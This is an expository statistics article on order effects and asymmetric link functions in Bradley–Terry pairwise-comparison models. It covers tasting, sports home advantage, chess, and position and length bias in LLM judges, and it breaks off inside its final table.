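# Order effects and asymmetric choice links in pairwise human and AI judgments

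## Pairwise comparisons and the symmetry that the Bradley–Terry model assumes

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two items is better. Researchers collect these judgments when a quality has no natural unit, such as the flavour of a coffee or the helpfulness of an answer. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, then converts many judgments into one score per item. The Bradley–Terry model does not account for the order in which a rater saw the two items, but raters often favour one position regardless of which item is in it. This tendency is called an order effect. Leaving it out of the model can distort the scores and anything that relies on them, including public rankings of AI systems and the training of new ones.

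People find it easier to compare two items than to rank a long list, and a direct comparison can separate items that would fall in the same category on a like/dislike scale (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). In tasting experiments, small sets of samples also limit sensory fatigue (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*).

A user asks a chatbot service why bread dough needs to rest. The page shows answers from two language models side by side, labeled A and B, and the user votes for one. A and B are slots, the positions in which an item can appear. Other layouts use left and right, or first and second. The service could just as well have swapped the two answers, and the question is whether the user would still have voted for the same one.

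Arena, a public website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley, collects votes of this kind. Users had submitted more than 10 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). The site hides the models' names until the user has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, these anonymous votes feed a Bradley–Terry ranking.

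The rater can also be an LLM judge, a large language model that receives a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator. Developers now routinely use LLM judges to rank chatbots and filter candidate outputs. Social scientists also use LLMs for pairwise judgments. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), for example, uses these judgments to place texts on a scale such as the negativity of an advertisement.

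*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two main uses of scores from chatbot comparisons. For ranking, the items are language models, and each receives one score that summarises its performance across many prompts. For training, the items are individual responses. A reward model learns from comparisons to score each response, and developers use those scores to train another model. The same formula links scores to choices in both cases.

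### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assigns every item i a positive strength π_i. When i meets j, the probability that i wins is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model in the late 1920s for chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it independently in 1952, and one of their examples had two tasters compare roast pork from hogs fed different diets.

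Most modern work uses an equivalent form based on log-odds. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, here 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, about 1.10. If each item's score s_i is the logarithm of its strength, the model becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The difference between the two scores is the quality gap, x. In the example the scores are 1.10 and 0, so x = 1.10 and σ(x) = 0.75, as before.

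Log-odds are convenient because they add. Suppose the weaker answer beats a third answer at odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of 0.69. The stronger answer must then beat the third at log-odds of 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, which is odds of 6 to 1 and a probability of 0.86. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit the statistician I. J. Good with deriving the model from this rule in 1955.

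The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. The scores don't show whether a person likes or dislikes the items overall. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

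Analysts estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. At these values, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons. Version 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4, scaled to sum to one, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They give version 2 an 83% chance of beating version 1, which it did in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%. Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 against each other, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, so the fitted strengths still imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time.

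Bradley's table of results lists the preferred version by row and the losing version by column, but it doesn't record which sample the taster tried first. The fitted strengths depend only on the total wins and on how often each pair was compared. If these totals were the same for a group of tasters who tend to prefer the first sample and a group with no such habit, the model would give both groups the same strengths. AI data can easily lose the order too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a paper on correcting LLM judges' rankings, warn against relabelling the preferred response as A when storing a comparison, because this erases the record of the slot in which it originally appeared.

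### What the symmetry condition means

The logistic curve is one example of a link function, F, the curve that turns a quality gap into a probability of being chosen. In the general family that Cattelan reviews, P(i beats j) = F(s_i − s_j), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a random variable symmetric about zero. That requirement gives the symmetry condition: for every gap x,

F(x) + F(−x) = 1.

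Let F(x) be the probability that a rater picks the item in the first slot, where x is that item's score minus the score of the item in the second slot. If answer i is first and answer j is second, the rater picks i with probability F(s_i − s_j).

Now swap the two answers. The rater picks j, which stands first, with probability F(s_j − s_i), and so picks i with probability 1 − F(s_j − s_i). Answer i has the same chance in both displays exactly when

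F(s_i − s_j) = 1 − F(s_j − s_i),

which is the symmetry condition again. A symmetric link is thus equivalent to the claim that swapping the display changes nothing except which answer carries which label. At x = 0 the condition forces F(0) = 1/2, so two equally good answers must split the votes evenly in either order.

The logistic curve has the required symmetry, because σ(−x) = 1/(1 + e^x) = 1 − σ(x). So does the normal curve used in the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Thurstone assumed that each item produces a sensation whose strength varies between occasions, normally distributed around the item's average, and that a person reports which of two sensations is stronger. The difference between two such sensations also follows a normal distribution, which is symmetric around its average.

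Bradley found that these two links give very similar results in practice, and Hamilton and colleagues agree. Neither link allows for an order effect. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a software package that offers both, and a third symmetric link, the cauchit. Users can add a separate term for order.

AI alignment researchers sometimes state symmetry as an explicit assumption. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, assume it along with a curve that rises steadily and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes. They explain that symmetry means a higher preference for one option implies a lower preference for the other. This always holds when both probabilities refer to a single display and ties are not allowed, because one option has to win. But when the probabilities come from two displays in opposite orders,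 symmetry is an empirical claim about raters that can be false.

The symmetry that the Bradley–Terry model assumes often fails for LLM judges. Some judges give a probability instead of a choice, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that the two probabilities for the same pair, one from each order, can fail to sum to one. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time, while all three LLM judges favoured the second response.

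### A slot advantage and a skewed curve

Symmetry can fail because one slot has an advantage. The simplest version adds a constant to the log-odds of the first-shown item:

P(rater picks the first item) = σ(x + β).

Here β is the order effect, which favours the first slot when positive and the second when negative. The curve keeps its logistic shape but shifts horizontally, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen at x = −β instead of at x = 0.

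Symmetry can also fail because the curve is skewed, approaching 1 at a different rate than it approaches 0. Shifting the curve sideways cannot fix this, because its two halves have different shapes. Links built from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided distribution used to model extreme values, are skewed in this way.

The table compares a symmetric curve with an example of each failure. The skewed curve is 1 − exp(−0.693e^x), where the constant 0.693 gives equally good items equal shares of the votes.

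| Probability of picking the first item | Items equally good: rater picks the first | Better item (gap of 1) in first slot: rater picks it | Better item (gap of 1) in second slot: rater picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: σ(x) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Slot advantage: σ(x + 0.5) | 62% | 82% | 62% |
| Skewed: 1 − exp(−0.693e^x) | 50% | 85% | 77% |

An experimenter can detect a slot advantage by checking whether a rater choosing between equally good items picks each position equally often. That check alone would miss this skewed curve, because the order affects the choices only when one item is better.

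A skewed curve also makes sense only after the analyst has chosen a reference slot. The plain complementary log-log curve, F(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(x)), equals 0.632 at x = 0. If it gave the probability that i beats j regardless of slot, two equally good items would each beat the other with probability 0.632, for a total of 1.264, which is impossible. The formula works if it gives the probability that the rater picks the first item, because the first item then wins with probability 0.632 and the second with probability 0.368. Describing the same rater from the second slot requires the mirror-image curve, 1 − F(−x). Choosing the reference slot is therefore part of specifying the model, though the choice makes no difference with a symmetric link.

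### Notation for order and sensitivity

Raters differ in how well they tell good items from bad ones, as well as in how strongly a slot attracts them. A fuller model has one number for each:

P(rater picks the first item) = σ(ax + β).

The sensitivity, a, measures how strongly the rater's log-odds respond to a quality gap. A rater with a = 0 ignores quality. When a = 2, a gap of 0.5 moves the log-odds as far as a gap of 1 does when a = 1. Doubling every score while halving every sensitivity would leave all predictions unchanged, so Liu and colleagues set one reference judge's sensitivity to 1 and measure the other judges' sensitivities relative to it. If all the votes share the same sensitivity, analysts can set a to 1, which only rescales the scores.

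The order effect β is in log-odds units, which are awkward to picture. A more direct measure is the net first-slot preference, D: for two equally good items, the probability of choosing the first minus the probability of choosing the second. With a logistic link,

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = tanh(β/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. D runs from −1, for a rater who always takes the second item, to 1, for a rater who always takes the first. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. Its D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The odds in favour of the first slot are 9 to 1, so β is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Older papers often work with the odds multiplier itself, e^β, which is 9 here.

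### Order effects in tasting and sport

Order effects came up in food tasting and sport long before AI evaluation. Henry Scheffé published an analysis of variance for paired comparisons that allowed for order effects in 1952, the same year as Bradley and Terry's paper. In sport, the advantage comes from playing at home, or from having the white pieces in chess. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added such advantages to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes their method as an additive shift to the log-odds.

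Bradley describes a simpler precaution, called balanced order, in which experimenters presented each pair equally often in both orders, hoping that the order effects would cancel out. Bradley observed that the order-effect models of the time gave no reason to think that balancing was exactly right.

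## A constant advantage for one position: the Davidson–Beaver and home-advantage models

In Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model, the item in the first slot gets a fixed multiplier on its strength. If items i and j have strengths π_i and π_j, then

P(i wins when i is first) = e^β π_i / (e^β π_i + π_j)

P(i wins when j is first) = π_i / (π_i + e^β π_j).

Taking log-odds gives a single formula for both displays:

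logit P(first wins) = s_first − s_second + β.

Here logit is the function that turns a probability into log-odds. The formula is the slot advantage from the previous section.

Suppose two answers have strengths 3 and 1 and the multiplier is 1.5, so that β is about 0.41. The stronger answer has odds of 4.5 to 1 in the first slot, an 82% chance of winning, and odds of 2 to 1 in the second, a 67% chance. Swapping the answers changes the log-odds by 2β, because the stronger answer loses the bonus and the other answer gains it. Published estimates may report either β or 2β. The home coefficient in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* is β, while the parameter α in Glickman's chess models is 2β.

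An earlier model by Robert Beaver and D. V. Gokhale (1975) added the advantage to the strength instead of multiplying by it. As Bradley sets it out, an item i has these chances against j:

P(i wins when i is first) = (π_i + δ) / (π_i + π_j)

P(i wins when j is first) = (π_i − δ) / (π_i + π_j).

The order term δ can differ from pair to pair. With strengths of 3 and 1 and δ = 0.4, the stronger item wins 85% of the time in the first slot and 65% in the second. If δ exceeds the strength of the weaker item, one of the probabilities becomes negative. So when one item is 99 times as strong as the other, the slot can change the win probability by at most one percentage point in each direction. Bradley calls this restriction awkward and prefers the multiplicative model, which works with any positive multiplier. Its probabilities also depend on the two strengths only through their ratio.

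### The likelihood equations

Let W_i be the number of comparisons that item i won, and let F be the number that the first-shown item won, whichever item it was. The log-likelihood of the Davidson–Beaver model is

βF + Σ s_i W_i − Σ log(e^(s_first + β) + e^(s_second)),

where the first sum runs over items and the second over comparisons. Setting the derivative for each parameter to zero gives two kinds of equation:

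W_i = the sum of i's fitted chances of winning, over all comparisons that include i

F = the sum of the first item's fitted chances of winning, over all comparisons.

The first kind of equation also holds in the plain Bradley–Terry model. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) describe the second as the one extra equation that the order effect requires. In sport, it sets the expected number of home wins over the season equal to the actual number.

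To fit the model, an analyst needs the item totals and F, along with the number of times each pair appeared in each order. With F included, the model would give different values of β for the two groups of tasters in the previous section.

With only one pair, the equations have a simple solution. Suppose A wins 80 of the 100 comparisons in which it appears before B, and 60 of the 100 in which it appears after B. The log-odds for A are log(80/20) = 1.39 when it appears first and log(60/40) = 0.41 when it appears second. The quality gap is their average, 0.90, and β is half their difference, 0.49.

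For larger datasets, the analyst can use ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison is a row, and its outcome is 1 if the first item won. The row has +1 in the first item's column, −1 in the second item's column, and 0 in the other item columns. The constant term is then β, as Hunter (2004) points out in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. Critchlow and Fligner (1991), in *Paired Comparison, Triple Comparison, and Ranking Experiments as Generalized Linear Models*, placed the order effect in a wider family of regression models that also covers Thurstone's normal curve and ties. Standard software could already fit all of these models.

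### Adding ties

Some comparisons allow a rater to call a tie. Roger Davidson had extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1970, and the 1977 paper with Beaver combined ties with order effects. Glickman uses a version from H. A. David's 1988 book, which gives each of the three outcomes a weight:

- first item i wins: e^(β/2) π_i
- second item j wins: e^(−β/2) π_j
- tie: ν √(π_i π_j)

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the three. The nonnegative parameter ν sets how common ties are. Dividing the first weight by the second gives e^β π_i/π_j, so the odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the model without ties. Increasing ν reduces the probabilities of a win and a loss by the same proportion.

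The order effect changes which pairs tie most often. In Davidson's 1970 model, a tie is most likely between equally strong items. With the order effect, a tie is most likely when the second item is stronger by exactly β, which cancels the first item's advantage.

The likelihood equations now match points instead of wins, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The equation for β matches the first slot's points, and another for ν matches the number of ties. Butler and Whelan also mention the shortcut of counting each tie as half a win and half a loss and keeping the two-outcome model. This breaks the model's assumption about how the votes vary, but they report that it can work well when the analyst wants the strengths and not the probabilities.

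### Home advantage in baseball, and a test for β

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* fits the model to games among seven baseball teams, taken from a textbook by Alan Agresti. The home team takes the place of the first-shown item. The estimate of β is 0.302 with a standard error of 0.131, so playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35. If two teams were equally good, the home team would win 57.5% of their games and lose 42.5%, which gives a net preference D of 0.15.

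An advantage of this size can change which team is favoured. Milwaukee has the highest fitted score, 0.144 above second-placed Detroit. The model gives Milwaukee a 61% chance of beating Detroit when they play in Milwaukee and a 46% chance when they play in Detroit.

The package's authors fitted the same games with and without the home term, which supplies what a likelihood-ratio test needs. The test works as follows:

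1. Fit the scores with β fixed at zero and record the maximum log-likelihood.
2. Fit the scores and β together and record the new maximum, which can't be lower.
3. Double the difference between the two.

If β is zero, the likelihood-ratio statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Software usually reports the deviance, a measure of misfit that falls by exactly this statistic when the analyst adds β to the model. For the baseball teams, the deviance drops from 44.053 to 38.643, a difference of 5.41, which gives a p-value of 0.02.

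A quicker check, the Wald test, divides the estimate by its standard error. Here the ratio is 2.31 and the p-value is 0.021, almost the same as in the previous test. Both tests indicate a home advantage, but its size is quite uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for β runs from 0.05 to 0.56, which corresponds to odds multipliers from 1.05 to 1.75.

Small order effects take a lot of data to detect. When the items are closely matched and each pair appears equally often in both orders, the standard error of β is roughly 2/√n for n comparisons. An effect of 0.1, which shifts an even contest to 52.5%, is twice its standard error only after about 1,600 comparisons. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent. Asking a deterministic LLM judge the same question ten times adds no information beyond the first answer, but the software would count ten comparisons.

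### When the comparisons can separate β from quality

If answer A always appears before answer B and wins 70% of the time, A may be better or the rater may favour the first slot. More votes in that order cannot distinguish between these explanations. A parameter is identifiable when no two of its values can produce the same choice probabilities, so β is not identifiable when the answers appear in only one order.

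Showing the pair in both orders is the obvious remedy, but it isn't the only one. Suppose three items meet in a ring, each pair in one order only, and a very large number of votes gives these log-odds for the first slot:

| Display | Log-odds that the first item wins | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | 1.0 | s_A − s_B + β = 1.0 |
| B before C | 0.5 | s_B − s_C + β = 0.5 |
| C before A | 0 | s_C − s_A + β = 0 |

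Each item's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so adding the three equations cancels the scores and leaves 3β = 1.5, which gives β = 0.5. Substituting this value gives gaps of 0.5 between A and B, 0 between B and C, and −0.5 between C and A. Answer A is therefore better than B and C by 0.5, and B and C are equally good.

A symmetric model (β = 0) could not fit these votes exactly, because the three gaps would have to sum to zero and the observed log-odds sum to 1.5.

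Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for combining LLM judges with human votes, give the general rule. They write the comparisons as a matrix with one column per item and one for the order effect. For the ring it looks like this:

| Display | A | B | C | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B before C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C before A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The item columns always sum to zero because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The matrix has N + 1 columns for N items, so its rank (the number of independent columns) is at most N. Cai and colleagues prove that the comparisons identify both β and the scores exactly when the rank is N. The ring has three items and its matrix has rank 3, so its comparisons identify both.

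Their equivalent cycle criterion is easier to check by hand. A cycle is a path along the comparisons that starts and ends at the same item. Each step scores +1 if the item it leaves appeared first, and −1 if that item appeared second. When the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items, the order effect is identifiable if and only if at least one cycle has a nonzero total.

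This is because, as in the worked example, adding the log-odds around a cycle cancels all the scores and leaves β times the total. A pair shown in both orders is a two-step cycle with a total of 2.

Every triangle passes this test because its total is the sum of three numbers that are each +1 or −1, and three odd numbers cannot add up to zero. If the third display above had put A before C instead of C before A, its log-odds would have been 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The walk from A to B to C and back to A would then have a total of 1, and β = 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, as before. An earlier condition from Hunter guarantees a unique answer only when the design contains a loop in which each item appears first against the next. This second triangle has no such loop, but it still identifies β.

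The ring gives a more precise estimate of β than the second triangle. In the ring, β is the average of three log-odds, so their random errors partly cancel. In the second triangle, β comes from adding and subtracting the three log-odds without averaging, so the errors accumulate. With 100 votes per pair and results close to even, the standard error of β is about 0.12 for the ring and 0.35 for the other triangle. An analyst who can choose the orders should therefore arrange them in rings or show each pair both ways.

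A design cannot separate the position advantage β from the items' scores if every comparison is between an item from one group and an item from another, and the first group always appears first. A developer might create this problem by testing several new chatbots against several old ones and always putting the new chatbot's answer in slot A. Any cycle must alternate between the groups, so its +1s and −1s sum to zero. Adding 0.5 to every new chatbot's score and subtracting 0.5 from β leaves every probability unchanged. The developer can still use the votes to rank the new chatbots against one another, and likewise the old ones, but not to tell whether the new group is better.

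A likelihood-ratio test is falsely reassuring here because the model with β fits exactly as well as the model without it, so the statistic is zero however strong the order effect is. The developer can fix the design by adding comparisons between two new chatbots or between two old ones. In a connected design, even one such pair creates a cycle whose total cannot be zero because it has an odd number of steps.

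Identification can also fail with more than two groups. Suppose A appears before B and D, and B and D both appear before C. The four comparisons form a square, and the walk from A to B to C to D and back to A totals 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the order in any one of these comparisons makes β identifiable.

Identifiability depends only on which pairs appeared in which order. Even when the model is identifiable, the votes can make the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite. If a judge chooses the first answer in every comparison, raising β always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. Hunter rules this out by requiring that, for every division of the teams into two groups, some team in each group beats a team in the other at home, and some team in each does so away. Every team must therefore win and lose at least once both at home and away. Hunter regards that as realistic for a baseball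 season, but it would often fail in a small set of LLM judgments.

Butler and Whelan provide an algorithm that finds which fitted probabilities have gone to 0 or 1. The R package also offers a bias-reduced fit, a modified form of maximum likelihood whose estimates are always finite.

### Why length is harder to separate than position

LLM judges can also favour longer or more elaborate answers. It seems natural to correct for this in the same way, by adding a length term:

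logit P(first wins) = s_first − s_second + c(ℓ_first − ℓ_second) + β,

where ℓ is an answer's length and c is the judge's taste for it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that, if every answer has its own free score and one fixed length, no set of comparisons can determine c. Adding an amount δℓ to each answer's score and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. A long answer that wins often may be good, or the judge may like length, and both explanations fit the votes equally well.

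The cycle argument explains why length differs from position. Length differences cancel around any cycle, just as the scores do, since (ℓ_A − ℓ_B) + (ℓ_B − ℓ_C) + (ℓ_C − ℓ_A) = 0. An answer keeps its length in every comparison, but it can appear first against one rival and second against another, so position effects need not cancel. The paper therefore finds that comparisons in varied orders can identify β but not c.

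The researchers checked this on 48 sets of answers, using four LLM judges. They moved c through a range of values and re-estimated the scores and the position term at each one. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software can still return a value for c if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the votes. The prior then determines how much of a long answer's success counts as bias.

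To fix this, they wrote each answer in a terse and an elaborate version and gave both the same quality score. A comparison between the two then depends only on c and β. With 40 base answers, the same check changed the log-likelihood by 172.7, which is strong evidence about the value of c. The method assumes that the two versions are equal in quality, which is plausible when the added words have no content but doubtful when they explain something.

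The impossibility result need not hold when the items are chatbots instead of single answers, because a chatbot's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, and that variation can identify a length coefficient. But the coefficient may partly reflect quality if a chatbot's longer answers are also its better ones.

### Order effects that vary by item, rater or strength

A single β implies that every item gains equally from the first slot. Some teams may gain more than others from playing at home. Butler and Whelan describe a model that treats "team i at home" and "team i away" as separate competitors, each with its own strength:

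P(i wins at home against j) = π_iH / (π_iH + π_jV),

where H marks the home strength and V the visiting strength. A team's own home advantage is the logarithm of π_iH/π_iV. The likelihood equations now match each team's home wins and away wins separately. Casalicchio (2013), in *Modelling Comparison Data with Ordinal Response*, includes order effects of both the common and the item-specific kind in models for graded answers, where a rater can also report how strongly one item is preferred.

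Item-specific effects require more varied comparisons. The ring of A, B and C determines a single β, but it links A's first-slot strength only to B's second-slot strength, B's first-slot strength only to C's second-slot strength, and C's first-slot strength only to A's second-slot strength. These three links share no strengths, so they give no common scale and cannot determine a separate β for each item. Showing all three pairs in both orders connects the six strengths.

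Butler and Whelan note that a single home advantage often fits the data adequately, but this may only mean there are too few games to reveal differences between teams. Bradley suggests using another likelihood-ratio test to check a related possibility, that the order effect differs from pair to pair. The test compares a model with a separate order effect for each pair to one with a single shared effect. With four items and all six pairs shown in both orders, the larger model has five extra parameters, so the test has five degrees of freedom.

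Raters differ too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports position terms of both signs among fifteen LLM judges, so a single β for all of them would average opposite habits. Cai and colleagues give each judge k its own order effect and its own set of scores:

logit P(judge k picks the first item) = s_k,first − s_k,second + β_k.

They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, presenting every comparison in both orders. Their method includes Wald tests of whether a judge has an order effect and whether two judges have the same effect.

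If the judges' scores are unrelated, each judge needs its own cycle with a nonzero total. Assuming that judges share some preferences relaxes this requirement. In the simplest case, where two judges have identical scores, one judge's triangle determines the quality gaps, and a single pair is then enough to determine the other judge's β. But any real difference in preference between the judges on that pair would look like an order effect.

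The advantage may also depend on how good the items are. In chess, strong players might make better use of the white pieces, which move first. Glickman, in a paper that the journal *Statistical Modelling* published online in December 2025, replaces the constant β with

β = ½(α₀ + α₁ × the average strength of the two players).

The same model lets draws become more common as players get stronger. Glickman fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open tournaments of 2006 to 2019. The estimate of α₀ is 0.363, with a 95% interval from 0.289 to 0.434. White therefore wins 54.5% of the games that aren't drawn between two players with strengths of zero (a rating of 1500 on the usual chess scale).

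The estimate of α₁ is 0.037, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.074. For two equal players rated about 1850, white's share rises by less than one percentage point, to 55.4%.

Glickman also compares models with the deviance information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower values are better. The full model scores 43,821, a version with no order effect scores 43,956, and a version whose order effect doesn't vary with strength scores 44,086. The constant-effect version's worse score than the no-effect version is hard to reconcile with the clear estimate of white's advantage, so the interval for α₁ is a safer guide to whether that advantage varies with strength. The interval supports at most a slight increase with strength. In a separate analysis of 11,802 decisive games between masters, Glickman found a similar hint of an increase and judged it inconclusive.

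In Glickman's model, the advantage depends on how good both players are, not on the difference in their skill. An order effect could also change how sensitive a rater is to the difference in quality. Experiments on human perception have tested this possibility directly.

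## Skewed noise and Gumbel-type links

A constant order effect shifts the link sideways without changing its shape. The shape depends on the rater's errors. In a random utility model, the rater perceives each item's quality with some random noise and picks the item with the larger total:

perceived quality of the first item = s_first + ε₁

perceived quality of the second item = s_second + ε₂.

The rater picks the first item when s_first + ε₁ > s_second + ε₂, that is, when ε₂ − ε₁ < x. The link F is therefore the cumulative distribution function of ε₂ − ε₁. In Thurstone's model, the noise is normal.

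Noise is skewed when large errors are more common in one direction than in the other. For example, a rater might judge most answers about right but occasionally overrate a fluent one badly. Skewed noise alone doesn't produce a skewed link.

### Why the skew cancels

Two noises are exchangeable when swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the errors (2, 0) are as likely as (0, 2). Independent noises from the same distribution are exchangeable, and correlated noises can be too, for example when a judge's generous mood raises both items' scores equally.

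Exchangeable noises always give a symmetric link. To prove it, write Z = ε₂ − ε₁.

1. Swapping the noises turns Z into −Z. The swap changes no probabilities, so Z and −Z have the same distribution.
2. Hence F(−x) = P(Z < −x) = P(−Z < −x) = P(Z > x).
3. If the noise is continuous, P(Z > x) = 1 − F(x), so F(x) + F(−x) = 1.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise. Exponential noise, for instance, is never negative and has a long right tail, but the difference between two independent draws follows the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) include the Laplace, normal and logistic links in one family of models with independent, identically distributed noise.

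We can't tell from pairwise votes which way the noise is skewed. If raters occasionally rated answers far too low instead of far too high, −ε would replace ε, but the difference between two answers' noise terms would have the same distribution.

### How Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve

The standard Gumbel distribution has the cumulative distribution function exp(−e^(−z)), with a peak at zero and a long right tail. If both items carry independent Gumbel noise, the first item wins with probability

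P(ε₂ < x + ε₁) = ∫ exp(−e^(−x−z)) · e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)) dz.

The first factor is the chance that ε₂ falls below x + z, and the rest is the density of ε₁ at z. Substituting t = e^(−z) gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−x))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = σ(x),

which is exactly the Bradley–Terry link. Multiplying both noises by τ changes it to σ(x/τ), so a noisier rater has a lower sensitivity, a = 1/τ.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) use this result in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* to connect Gumbel noise to language model training. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also assumes Gumbel noise, for human annotators. Both papers still arrive at the ordinary symmetric model.

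### Noise that differs between slots

A rater might read the first answer closely and skim the second, so that the two noises are no longer exchangeable. The effect on the link depends on how the noises differ.

If the rater overrates the first item by 0.3 on average and the errors are otherwise alike, the link shifts by 0.3, which is the additive order effect β again. If the errors are independent and normal, with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 3, their difference is still normal and centred on zero, so the link stays symmetric and only the sensitivity falls.

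A skewed link needs both skewed noise and a difference between the slots. Suppose the noises are independent Gumbels, but the second has half the scale of the first. When the items are equally good, the first item wins 54.6% of the time, and the link is skewed.

In the limiting case, the second item has no noise at all. The first item then wins when ε₁ > −x, so

P(first wins) = 1 − exp(−exp(x)).

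This is the complementary log-log link. If only the second item has Gumbel noise, the first item wins when ε₂ < x, which gives the mirror-image curve exp(−exp(−x)).

### The numbers behind the complementary log-log link

Under the complementary log-log link, the odds that the first item wins are exp(e^x) − 1, where x is the first item's quality minus the second's. When the two are equal (x = 0), the odds are 1.72 to 1, so the first item wins 63.2% of the time and the log-odds are 0.54. The log-odds rise to 2.65 at x = 1 and fall to −0.81 at x = −1. The same difference in quality therefore moves the log-odds by 2.11 when the better item is first and by 1.35 when it is second.

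The Gumbel distribution's uneven tails cause this difference. An item that leads by 1 loses if its noise falls below −1, which happens 6.6% of the time, while an item that trails by 1 wins if its noise exceeds 1, which happens 30.8% of the time.

The link therefore combines an order effect with a slope that depends on which slot holds the better item. The size of the order effect at x = 0 depends partly on the convention for centering the noise. Standard Gumbel noise peaks at zero, but 63.2% of its values are positive. Shifting the noise so that its median is zero gives equally good items equal shares of the votes, as in the skewed curve tabulated at the start. Shifting it so that its mean is zero gives the first item 43%. An analyst should therefore include a constant c and a sensitivity a, as in P = 1 − exp(−exp(ax + c)), and estimate both from the votes.

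With unequal noise, a 50% win rate no longer means equal quality. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, gives the general rule for raters who pick the item with the larger sum of quality and noise. Let q be the probability that the first item's noise exceeds the second's. If q is the same for every pair, the first item is at least as good as the second exactly when it wins with probability q or more. Exchangeable noises have q = 1/2. For the plain complementary log-log link, q is 0.632, so a first item that wins 55% of the time is worse than the second by 0.23 on the link's scale. If q varies between pairs, a single threshold can fail.

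Komarova also shows that inattention can move the threshold when the noises are exchangeable. Suppose a rater considers only the first answer 10% of the time and compares both answers otherwise. The threshold is then 55%, and the first answer wins at least 10% of the time however bad it is. Unequal noise creates no such floor, so pairs with a very large quality gap can help distinguish the two explanations.

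### Noise that differs between items

Noise can also come from the items. Suppose A and C are dense technical answers that raters judge with independent Gumbel noise, and B is a one-line answer that they judge without error. A has a score of 1, B has 0 and C has −1.

Answer A beats answer B 93.4% of the time (log-odds of 2.65), and B beats answer C 69.2% of the time (log-odds of 0.81). If log-odds added up as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, A would beat C 97% of the time. A beats C only 88% of the time, because A and C have exchangeable noises and the logistic link applies to them with a gap of 2.

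Swapping the slots doesn't change any of these probabilities, so there is no order effect. The votes still violate the Bradley–Terry model because no single curve describes every pair.

### Telling a skewed link from a constant order effect

Data from one pair shown in both orders cannot distinguish a complementary log-log link from a logistic link with an order effect β. The complementary log-log link gives win rates of 93.4% and 30.8% for gaps of +1 and −1, and a logistic link gives the same rates with gaps of ±1.73 and a β of 0.92.

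Several pairs with different gaps can. For each pair, the analyst averages the log-odds of a first-slot win over the two orders. With a logistic link, this average is β for every pair. With the complementary log-log link, the average grows with the gap:

| Size of gap | First item wins when it is better | First item wins when it is worse | Average log-odds for the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.54 |
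| 1 | 93.4% | 30.8% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 12.7% | 2.73 |

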